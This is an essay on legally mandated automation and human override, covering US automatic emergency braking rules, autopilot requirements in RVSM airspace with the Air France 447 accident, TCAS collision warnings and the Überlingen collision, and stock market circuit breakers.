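The larger dispute is over whether the technology is ready. Carmakers wanted the tests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and feared that banning all contact would cause more false braking. In 2024 NHTSA found that concern speculative. It said one car in its tests already met the requirements on most runs, and the share of vehicles avoiding a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in a single model year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

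On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that the technology has improved less than expected and that model year 2025 cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, a problem it had dismissed two years earlier. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. It found the decision especially puzzling because the same government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

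A two-year delay will lead to avoidable deaths if the systems are ready, but if they are not, it could keep the agency from repeating the truck case, in which it discovered the faults only after the equipment was on the road. Drivers will have some protection in the meantime. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary agreement have met its target of fitting emergency braking to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The agreement requires far less than the law will, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests.

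Nearly all new cars already have emergency braking, so if drivers are becoming less attentive to the road ahead, the mandate can't be the cause. It could add to any such effect later by making the systems good enough for people to rely on and by removing the off-switch.

### Comparing the designs

| Mandate | Override in the moment | Off-switch | At restart | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
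| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | None for a driver who left the belt stowed | None in normal use | Always active | Congress banned the requirement after 14 months |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1975 | None while the computer releases a brake | Not required; some owners disconnected the device | Active, if it worked | A court suspended the requirement in 1978; NHTSA restored it in 1995 |
| Speed assistance, EU | Press the accelerator further, or ignore the warning | Yes | On | In force for all new cars since July 2024 |
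| Emergency braking, US | Left to the manufacturer | Banned, with exceptions | On, with one exception | Due in 2029; NHTSA has proposed 2031 |

The right to refuse helps a mandate last, but these cases suggest that it matters most when the machine often interferes with the driver. The interlock affected unwilling drivers every time they started the car. Speed assistance can interrupt drivers several times in one journey, and an EU mandate without an override might well have met the same opposition. Antilock brakes act rarely, and once they were reliable, the mandate survived without an off-switch. Emergency braking also acts rarely, so American drivers may accept it without a switch too, provided that it seldom brakes without reason. Drivers whose cars brake hard on an empty motorway will want a switch, which Standard No. 127 bars manufacturers from supplying.

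## Required autopilot use at cruising altitude

Airline pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, but if they do so at cruising altitude, they normally have to ask air traffic control for more separation from other aircraft or leave that altitude.

Controllers used to keep aircraft at least 2,000 feet apart vertically between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where most jets cruise. The requirement exists because they now keep them 1,000 feet apart, under what aviation authorities call reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). An aircraft may normally fly in RVSM airspace only if it has equipment that holds its altitude automatically.

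### Why 1,000 feet requires an autopilot

Halving the separation raised the number of cruising levels in the band from seven to thirteen. Airlines save fuel because more flights can use an efficient altitude, and controllers can handle crossing traffic more easily, according to *Operational Policy/Procedures for Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM) in the Domestic U.S.*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots. But small errors in altitude matter more.

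An aircraft calculates its altitude from the outside air pressure. Pressure changes more slowly with height at high altitude, so the same measurement error produces a larger error in altitude. An error of one hectopascal amounts to about 27 feet at sea level and 88 feet at 35,000 feet. The aircraft also disturbs the air it measures. Engineers call the resulting difference between the displayed altitude and the aircraft's actual pressure altitude the altimetry system error. The American regulation, which James Albright reproduces on his website for pilots, generally limits this error to 200 feet.

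An autopilot cannot correct an error in the altitude measurement it relies on. It will hold the wrong altitude, and the transponder will normally report the same wrong altitude to controllers. The rules therefore require two independent systems for measuring altitude, and authorities also check from outside how accurately each aircraft keeps its height. In the United States they can do this with the position signals that aircraft broadcast in normal flight.

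The autopilot compares the altitude measured by the aircraft's instruments with the one the crew has selected, and moves the control surfaces on the tail to remove any difference. In smooth air, it must keep the aircraft within 65 feet of the selected altitude, or 130 feet in some older designs. A separate alert warns the crew if the difference exceeds 200 feet, or 300 feet in older designs.

A pilot would find it hard to hold altitude as precisely as an autopilot for hours at a time. At 35,000 feet, an airliner flying at 82% of the speed of sound covers about 470 nautical miles an hour. If its path tilts up or down by one degree, it climbs or descends about 830 feet a minute and will be 300 feet off its altitude in about 22 seconds.

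Suppose the lower of two aircraft is 200 feet too high because of altimeter error and another 65 feet too high because of autopilot error, while the upper one is too low by the same amounts. The gap between them shrinks from 1,000 feet to 470. If each had drifted by 300 feet instead of 65, the gap would be zero, whereas under the old separation it would still be 1,000 feet. Errors rarely combine this badly, and the international standards are based on probabilities rather than a worst case. But the example shows why RVSM needs both accurate altimeters and precise flying.

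The regulation, as quoted in *RVSM Altitude Notes*, requires American operators to report every event in which an aircraft strays 300 feet or more from its assigned altitude or its altimetry system error reaches 245 feet. The FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* also directs managers of control centres to ensure that staff record height deviations of 300 feet or more and forward them to the agency.

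RVSM began over the North Atlantic in March 1997. It reached the United States, adjoining airspace in Canada and Mexico, and the Caribbean and South American regions on 20 January 2005, and it now applies worldwide. Airlines have little practical choice but to comply, because jets cruising below 29,000 feet to avoid the requirement would burn much more fuel.

The law probably added few autopilots to airliners, which had used them for decades. The regulation also accepts some older autopilot designs with a wider tolerance, so their owners did not have to replace them. The law is more likely to have changed how freely pilots could switch autopilots off.

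### What exactly is compulsory

The American regulation forbids anyone to fly a civil aircraft in RVSM airspace unless the aircraft and its operator meet certain standards. Among other things, the aircraft "must be equipped with at least one automatic altitude control system". The system must be able to keep the aircraft within the 65-foot or 130-foot tolerance, so a broken system does not meet the standard. The text that Albright reproduces does not require the pilot to switch the system on.

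The FAA's guidance document *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019) says that an automatic altitude control system "must be operative and engaged during level cruise". The crew may disengage the system when circumstances require it, such as in turbulence or to retrim the aircraft (readjust the controls so that the aircraft flies level without constant pressure on them).

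The circular's instruction that the autopilot "must" stay engaged is not necessarily law, because the circular uses "must" both for regulatory requirements and for what a system needs in order to work properly. The instruction appears in a list of policies that operators are to include in their training and procedures. An earlier edition, the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in RVSM Airspace* (2009), states that the circular "is not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation".

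The distinction makes little practical difference to most airline pilots. An airline applying for RVSM authorisation has to submit its policies and procedures, and the simplest way to satisfy the regulator is to adopt the recommended ones. Once these are in the company's manual, its pilots have to follow them. Some airlines go much further than RVSM requires. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes policies that range from "mandating the use of full automation at all times", apart from take-off and landing, to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain altitude.

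Read strictly, the American guidance on autopilot use applies only to level cruise, so a pilot could still fly a climb or descent through the band by hand, provided the aircraft did not overshoot its new level by more than 150 feet.

### What happens when the autopilot fails

If an airliner's altitude hold stops working while it is cruising at 35,000 feet, the pilot holds the assigned level by hand as well as possible and tells the controller "Unable RVSM due equipment". The crew should watch for nearby aircraft through the windows and on the collision-avoidance display, and turn on the exterior lights.

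The pilot also asks to leave RVSM airspace, unless staying is better in the situation. The controller provides 2,000 feet of vertical separation, or enough horizontal separation, and normally clears the aircraft out of that airspace. If the aircraft passes to another controller before it leaves, the pilot repeats the phrase. Once the fault has cleared, the controller can ask the crew to confirm that they can resume RVSM.

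The FAA prescribes the same response if every primary altimeter fails, so it treats a pilot who can see the altitude but has to hold it by hand the same as one with no reliable altitude reading. If only one of the two primary altimeters fails, the crew checks the other against the standby instrument, informs the controller and may normally stay at cruising altitude.

The procedure for turbulence is more flexible. If rough air moves the aircraft by about 200 feet or more, the pilot reports "Unable RVSM due turbulence", and the controller tries to steer the aircraft so it does not pass directly above or below another. The crew may then ask for a different altitude but does not have to leave the band.

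Pilots can still fully override the autopilot, and the RVSM rules do not prevent them from disconnecting it if it malfunctions. But the procedures treat hand flying in level cruise as the result of a fault or bad weather, and the standard radio phrases include none for a pilot who wants to practise.

Controllers could give airline pilots room to practice flying by hand. They already let some aircraft that do not meet reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) standards, such as military aircraft and air ambulances, fly in American RVSM airspace with 2,000 feet of separation. Giving ordinary airliners the same separation would use up the extra flight levels that RVSM was meant to create.

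### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from the plane's recorders.

Shortly after 2:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The other had more than twice as many in total, including 4,479 on the type. They were cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence.

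At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air so the computers can calculate airspeed. Because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, the computers also stopped controlling engine thrust and switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

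The aircraft rolled to the right. The co-pilot took the controls, moved the sidestick sharply from side to side to level the wings, and also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft reached a climb rate of 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

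The stall warning had already sounded briefly. It began again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds, during which neither man mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

The original fault corrupted the speed on the left-hand display for 29 seconds and on the right-hand display for at most 61. The engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots throughout. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed very little.

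### How much the airspace rule explains

The BEA's list of causes includes the absence of any high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but it does not include the airspace rule. The investigators added that existing training did not make up for "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". RVSM probably contributed to this lack of manual flying, but it is hard to say how much, because crews who cross an ocean at night have good reasons to use the autopilot even when no regulator requires it, and they did so before 1997.

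The accident looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. The two co-pilots qualified on their first airliner in 1998 and 2004, after RVSM had begun, and there is no sign that either had learned to fly an airliner by hand at cruising altitude. The captain had trained earlier, and his simulator sessions included a stall exercise at 33,000 feet. He did not recognise the stall either, but he returned to the cockpit after it had fully developed, when the alarms were confusing, so we can't tell whether his training would have helped him at the start.

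The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases of the same fault, in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but none of the aircraft stalled. These crews were also flying at altitudes where pilots hardly ever fly by hand, so lack of practice alone cannot explain the crash. The BEA left out several other cases for lack of data.

They also show why controllers want an autopilot to hold altitude. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. That was accurate enough to fly safely, but a deviation that large could have eliminated the vertical separation from the next level.

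Training explains more than the airspace rule does. Both co-pilots had practised stalls in a simulator, but at about 10,000 feet, when they expected the warning and knew what to do. At high altitude the wings are already much closer to the angle that sets off the warning, so small control movements are enough to trigger it. Both had also practised for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but without the many messages that appeared on the real flight. Air France could have taught manual flying at 35,000 feet in a simulator without breaking any airspace rule. Its training met the legal requirements, so the regulators share responsibility for the gap. They had accepted that the autopilot would normally fly the cruise, but had not made sure that pilots practised taking over from it there.

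The BEA attributed the Air France co-pilot's abrupt movements in the first few seconds to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice. In 2003, both pilots of another A330 also pulled back on the stick when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as it would go. But they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded and kept their altitude within 600 feet. Surprise does not explain why the Air France co-pilot went on pulling back, and the BEA could offer only possible reasons for that.

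The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet, and the co-pilot may have been trying to return to his assigned level. In RVSM airspace, a real loss of that size would be a reportable event. The demand for exact altitude may therefore have encouraged him to climb, although this is speculation.

The cockpit made recovery harder. The crew received no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. Once the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers discarded their readings of the wings' angle to the air, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose.

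Airline policy seems to have mattered less. Air France had split Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed into two parts, and told crews to perform the emergency part from memory only if the fault dangerously affected the flight. But none of the thirteen other crews carried out the procedure either, and nine of those crews flew for other airlines. An internal Air France review found that the flying skills of its long-haul pilots were sometimes poor. Long flights give pilots little practice in any case. In the six months before the accident, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings.

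Most plausibly, surprise led to the first mistake, and inadequate training made it much harder to correct. The airspace rule contributed less, by discouraging practice that few long-haul crews would have sought anyway. The BEA investigated only to improve safety, and left the French courts to decide whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable.

### Advice to practise somewhere else

Before the Air France 447 accident, research published by Britain's CAA had found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, but few studies of whether they might lose their manual flying skills. After the accident, the BEA recommended that EASA require regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

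In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002, urging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. According to NBAA (2013), the American association for business aviation, the alert recommends that crews turn off the autopilot when their workload is low, including in cruise outside RVSM airspace. That April, EASA advised airlines to find suitable opportunities for manual flying practice, and listed non-RVSM altitudes among the factors to consider.

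The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) gave American airlines fuller guidance on manual flying, managing automation and monitoring the flight path. FAA regulations already require airlines to train pilots in these subjects, but the circular's advice on how to do so is not binding.

EASA revised its bulletin in June 2025 and kept the reference to non-RVSM altitudes. The agency accepts that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual flying skills and could weaken them. But it takes a more cautious view than the FAA, whose circular, according to EASA, suggests the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully the conditions in which pilots may practise manual flying on commercial flights, write those conditions into their manuals, and use flight data to check whether the practice makes flying less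 precise. Its advice is voluntary, and the agency decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

Hand flying takes up attention that a pilot could give to monitoring, and passengers have not agreed to take part in a training exercise. But manual skill does seem to depend on practice, according to a simulator study of 126 airline pilots described by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. A crew that practises can also take the risk of hand flying in calm weather and light traffic, whereas an autopilot can fail at any time.

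Neither regulator's advice will have much effect if airlines don't let pilots follow it. In a 2019 survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, only 36% of responding pilots said their company's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. In the same survey, 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

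The advice also leaves out the altitudes where Air France 447 got into trouble. Airliners fly through the air below 29,000 feet on every flight but seldom cruise there, and few cruise above 41,000 feet. Hand flying during a climb or an approach keeps up a pilot's general feel for the controls, but it does not teach how small the margin before a stall is in thin air. For most airline pilots, the only practical place to fly by hand in level cruise at 35,000 feet is a simulator. The BEA warned that simulator sessions follow a script that pilots more or less know in advance, so they do not reproduce the shock of a real failure.

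## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

If two airliners at cruising altitude lose the 1,000 feet of vertical distance that should separate them, a computer on each aircraft determines whether its crew should climb or descend. The law requires the pilots to follow that direction, but in most aircraft they switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

International rules call the equipment ACAS, and the American version is known as TCAS. The United States has required it in airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses. European countries followed in 2000. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, which mattered in the system's worst failure so far, a 2002 collision over the German town of Überlingen. The main account of that accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident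 investigation agency.

### How the system chooses who climbs

Each aircraft sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. Its computer uses the reply time to work out the other aircraft's distance and a directional antenna to work out its direction. The reply normally includes the other aircraft's altitude. Every second, the computer estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.

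For two aircraft on a collision course, the time to collision is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. At Überlingen, the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when the first warning sounded. That gives 50 seconds, which is how long after the warning they collided.

Above 20,000 feet, the first warning, called a traffic advisory, comes about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other. It only prepares the crew. *ACAS Bulletin 19*, a safety bulletin for pilots and controllers, explains that pilots must not manoeuvre because of a traffic advisory alone and must keep following the controller's instructions.

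At about 35 seconds, the computer issues a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have the equipment, their computers exchange data so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. Normally the higher aircraft climbs, so that the two don't cross. The usual target is 1,500 feet a minute, which a green arc marks on the pilot's instruments. The system is designed for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds and changes the vertical speed with a gentle acceleration of a quarter of a g.

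Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are 35 seconds from meeting, and one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Each crew takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. Each aircraft then moves about 710 feet before they meet, so they pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, they still pass about 710 feet apart. But if the crew told to climb descends at the same rate as the other, both aircraft arrive at the same altitude. Going the wrong way is therefore much more dangerous than not responding, because it cancels out the other crew's correct manoeuvre.

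The computers can strengthen or reverse an advisory if it isn't working. The version in use in 2002 could reverse one only under strict conditions, so that pilots would not lose trust in a system that kept changing direction. One condition was that the aircraft had already swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart in altitude.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

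The controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. He was busy with a delayed Airbus at the other desk. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
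|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins to order a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to climb, as the crew starts to descend | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | Advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
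| 21:35:24 | Advisory to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A third pilot on the Tupolev, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The third pilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller's second order interrupted the discussion. When the advisory to climb faster came, the third pilot spoke up again, but nobody pursued the point.

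The computers did not reverse the advisories because both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Engineers later improved the reversal logic for such cases.

The pilots could not have relied on their eyes. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but in the dark at high altitude, neither crew could judge the other plane's height or path until the last few seconds. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to the right, when it was to the left.

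### Why the two crews chose differently

The rules at the time gave both crews some support. ICAO's operating procedures described the system as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". An ICAO letter pointed to much firmer guidance to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, especially when both aircraft had the system, but that guidance was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. European regulators had issued a leaflet in 1998 that advised pilots to follow the advisory over a controller's conflicting order, but it had no legal force for either airline.

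The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. It called the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout the most important means of avoiding a collision, and it described the response to an advisory as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory.

The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, though not with a controller ordering the opposite. The Tupolev's pilots had completed a course and passed a test, but had no simulator practice. According to their airline, they had never encountered a real advisory. In the first half of 2002, the two pilots at the controls had made only 12 and 4 flights outside Russia with the system.

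The BFU named the controller's late order and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the unclear rules and the staffing in Zurich. The investigators believed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. This is plausible, because the crew had begun to descend just as the advisory came, and obeying it would have meant reversing that descent. German and Swiss courts later considered who was liable.

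### The duty to follow

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories, even when a controller had ordered otherwise. The next month, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter from the European air traffic organisation, warned that wrong responses seriously reduced the system's benefit. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. According to IATA guidance based on ICAO's provisions, pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must notify the controller at once.

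The European rule, SERA.11014, also requires pilots to follow a collision warning "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority. The rule also forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the one instructed, and it makes no exception to this ban. A crew that is told to climb but has good reason not to may therefore stay level, but should not descend.

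American law is more permissive. Section 91.123 of the federal aviation regulations lets a pilot deviate from a controller's clearance in response to a resolution advisory, but does not require the pilot to follow the advisory. The FAA's 2001 guidance, which the BFU quotes, recommended an immediate response unless this would endanger the flight or the crew could clearly see the other aircraft and be sure of staying apart. The second exception gives pilots more discretion than the European rule does.

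### How often pilots comply

The most detailed European figures come from a EUROCONTROL study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection, and serviceability* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess the response to 1,032 of them.

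They measured compliance in two ways. The first compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. The second, applied to 894 advisories, allows for a five-second reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

| Response after eight seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 24% | 31% |
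| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |

The remaining pilots responded too strongly. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming and cited the finding that 34% of pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, as IFATCA, the controllers' federation, reported. That figure is almost certainly far too high. Most of the advisories told a climbing or descending crew to level off. An aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute would still be climbing at about 1,050 after eight seconds, even if its pilot responded exactly as the designers assumed, and the first method would count this as an opposite response. Among advisories to stop climbing, the share of apparently opposite responses fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after sixteen, which suggests that many of these pilots were only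 slow.

The second method is fairer but still gives worrying results. When told to climb or descend rather than level off, only about a third of pilots responded correctly, and about a quarter did not respond measurably within eight seconds. Crews in level flight, as both were at Überlingen, did worst. Of 38 such crews told to climb or descend, two responded correctly and 24 did not respond measurably in that time. The sample is small, and radar measures vertical speed less accurately than an aircraft's own recorder.

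A separate survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA covered 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. Pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, in 45% of those cases because they could see the other aircraft. The survey put opposite responses at 6%. Pilots may forget or understate mistakes, so the survey and the radar data probably err in different ways. Together they suggest that pilots rarely go the wrong way but often respond too weakly or too late. Neither study compares behaviour before and after the rules changed, so neither shows how much the legal duty improved compliance.

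Some crews could not have complied because the system was not giving the advisories that pilots must obey. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% flew for at least five minutes in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They thought most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. A further 1.4% flew with the system out of action, which the rules allow for a limited number of days.

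### Obedience as a skill

The duty to follow advisories has probably reduced pilots' skill in judging whether another aircraft will hit them only a little, because they were already unreliable at this at night and at high closing speeds. They can judge better in daylight at low altitude, where the duty may discourage some pilots from using a skill they have.

Following an advisory takes skill, because the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, find the right vertical speed within seconds and perhaps ignore a controller who is urgently ordering the opposite. Some advisories have been hard to understand. Learmount, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, described an Airbus A319 crew that responded to "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster. The current version of the system uses "level off" instead.

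Pilots get little practice in responding to advisories in flight. The radar study recorded 1,256 first advisories in nine million flight hours, or about one for every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year in that airspace might receive one every ten years. Pilots have to get the rest of their practice in simulators, and EUROCONTROL recommends realistic exercises without advance warning. These would avoid the predictability of simulator sessions, which the BEA criticised after the Air France 447 crash.

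The Airbus A380 and A350 can automatically fly the climb or descent required by a collision warning. Airbus introduced this feature partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The feature should help with weak and late responses, but it also leaves crews with even less practice for when the automatic manoeuvre is unavailable.

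Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes control after the pilot reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance or returning to it. This procedure depends on the controller knowing about the advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, when the radio frequency became free, and the Zurich radar screen first showed the descent eight seconds before the collision. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. Many transponders can now do so, and the radar study obtained its data this way.

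### Whether a duty to obey is better than judgement

A crew with 35 seconds left cannot consult the controller, compare information and still have time to manoeuvre. The computer updates its estimate every second, while the Zurich radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for deciding than the system provides.

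The argument is stronger because the two aircraft's manoeuvres are coordinated. A crew that uses its own judgement also affects whether the other crew's manoeuvre will work, usually without knowing what that manoeuvre is. If the Boeing's pilots had ignored their advisory and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. Their obedience contributed to the collision, although they had no way of knowing that the other crew was disobeying. Obedience can therefore be dangerous when only one crew obeys, which supports a rule that binds every crew.

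Two objections to the duty are stronger. The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so an advisory could send a crew towards traffic that only the pilots can see. Coordination is also less common than one would expect from the argument, since only one of the two aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters in the European radar study. In those cases, a crew that could see the other aircraft clearly might sometimes have been right to stay on course, and a strict duty would then have caused a needless manoeuvre.

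Pilots cannot tell from the cockpit whether the other crew has also received an advisory, and they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, but a wrong guess can be fatal. This justifies a general duty to follow advisories, with its narrow exception for safety. The case for banning manoeuvres opposite to the advisory is even stronger, because if a crew merely stays level, the other crew's manoeuvre may still work.

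## Automatic trading halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move by a set amount, to give people time to think. Unlike the equipment in cars and cockpits, it stops computers as well as people. Traders can only wait during a halt, whereas a pilot who receives a collision warning still has to fly the manoeuvre.

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that people hoped a pause would calm a panic and keep prices from falling further than the news justified, but nobody expected it to change the direction of prices.

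### The American market-wide breaker

Under the current rule, all trading in American shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only the 20% level applies.

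On 11 March 2020 the index closed at 2,741.38. The first trigger for the next day was 7% below that, at 2,549.48. People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed the other two as 2,385.00 and 2,193.10. The index crossed the first trigger at 9:35:44 a.m., and exchanges began to reopen 15 minutes later. The index later fell as low as about 2,479, down 9.58% from the previous close but still well above the second trigger.

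The index's publisher calculates a new value every second. A central data system compares each value with the triggers and, if one is reached, alerts the exchanges, which stop matching orders. Traders can generally still enter and cancel orders during the halt. Each share then reopens with an auction, in which the exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price.

Part of this process still depends on a phone call. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote after four halts in March 2020, describes how staff at CME, the exchange that trades futures on the index, learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped their own market by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts changed hands.

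Choosing the triggers has been difficult. The first were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which equalled 12% and 19% in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that by 1996 the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a fall of 4.5% halted trading for half an hour. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7.2% and closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that neither halt had been justified.

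In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with a first trigger of 10%. This did not halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. The present triggers date from 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, made them permanent in an order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

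### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide breaker does not help when a single share collapses. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan therefore prohibits trades outside a price band around each share's reference price, which is its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side for most of the day. If the reference price is $25, the lower limit is $23.75 and the upper limit is $26.25.

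Suppose sellers rush in and the lowest offer for the share drops to $23.75. The share then enters a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

The bands trigger a pause when a price falls suddenly but not when it falls steadily, because the reference price follows the market. A share that lost 1% a minute would usually stay less than 5% below its reference price, so it could lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. A steady fall across the market can still trigger the market-wide breaker, because it measures from the previous day's close.

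### Who can override a halt

Neither traders nor the exchange can override a halt. Under an earlier version of the New York Stock Exchange rule, which the blog BrokeAndBroker quotes, the exchange "shall halt trading in all stocks and shall not reopen" before the set time. Exchanges have some discretion over individual stocks, but mainly to stop trading more often. For example, the listing exchange may declare a pause when the highest bid has fallen below the price band, the lowest asking price has not, and trading looks abnormal.

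American securities law lets the SEC suspend an exchange's rules by emergency order, so in principle it could lift a halt. A 15-minute halt would normally end before the SEC could act, so the power matters more if a 20% fall has closed the market for the day, or if a circuit breaker is so badly designed that the SEC wants to withdraw it.

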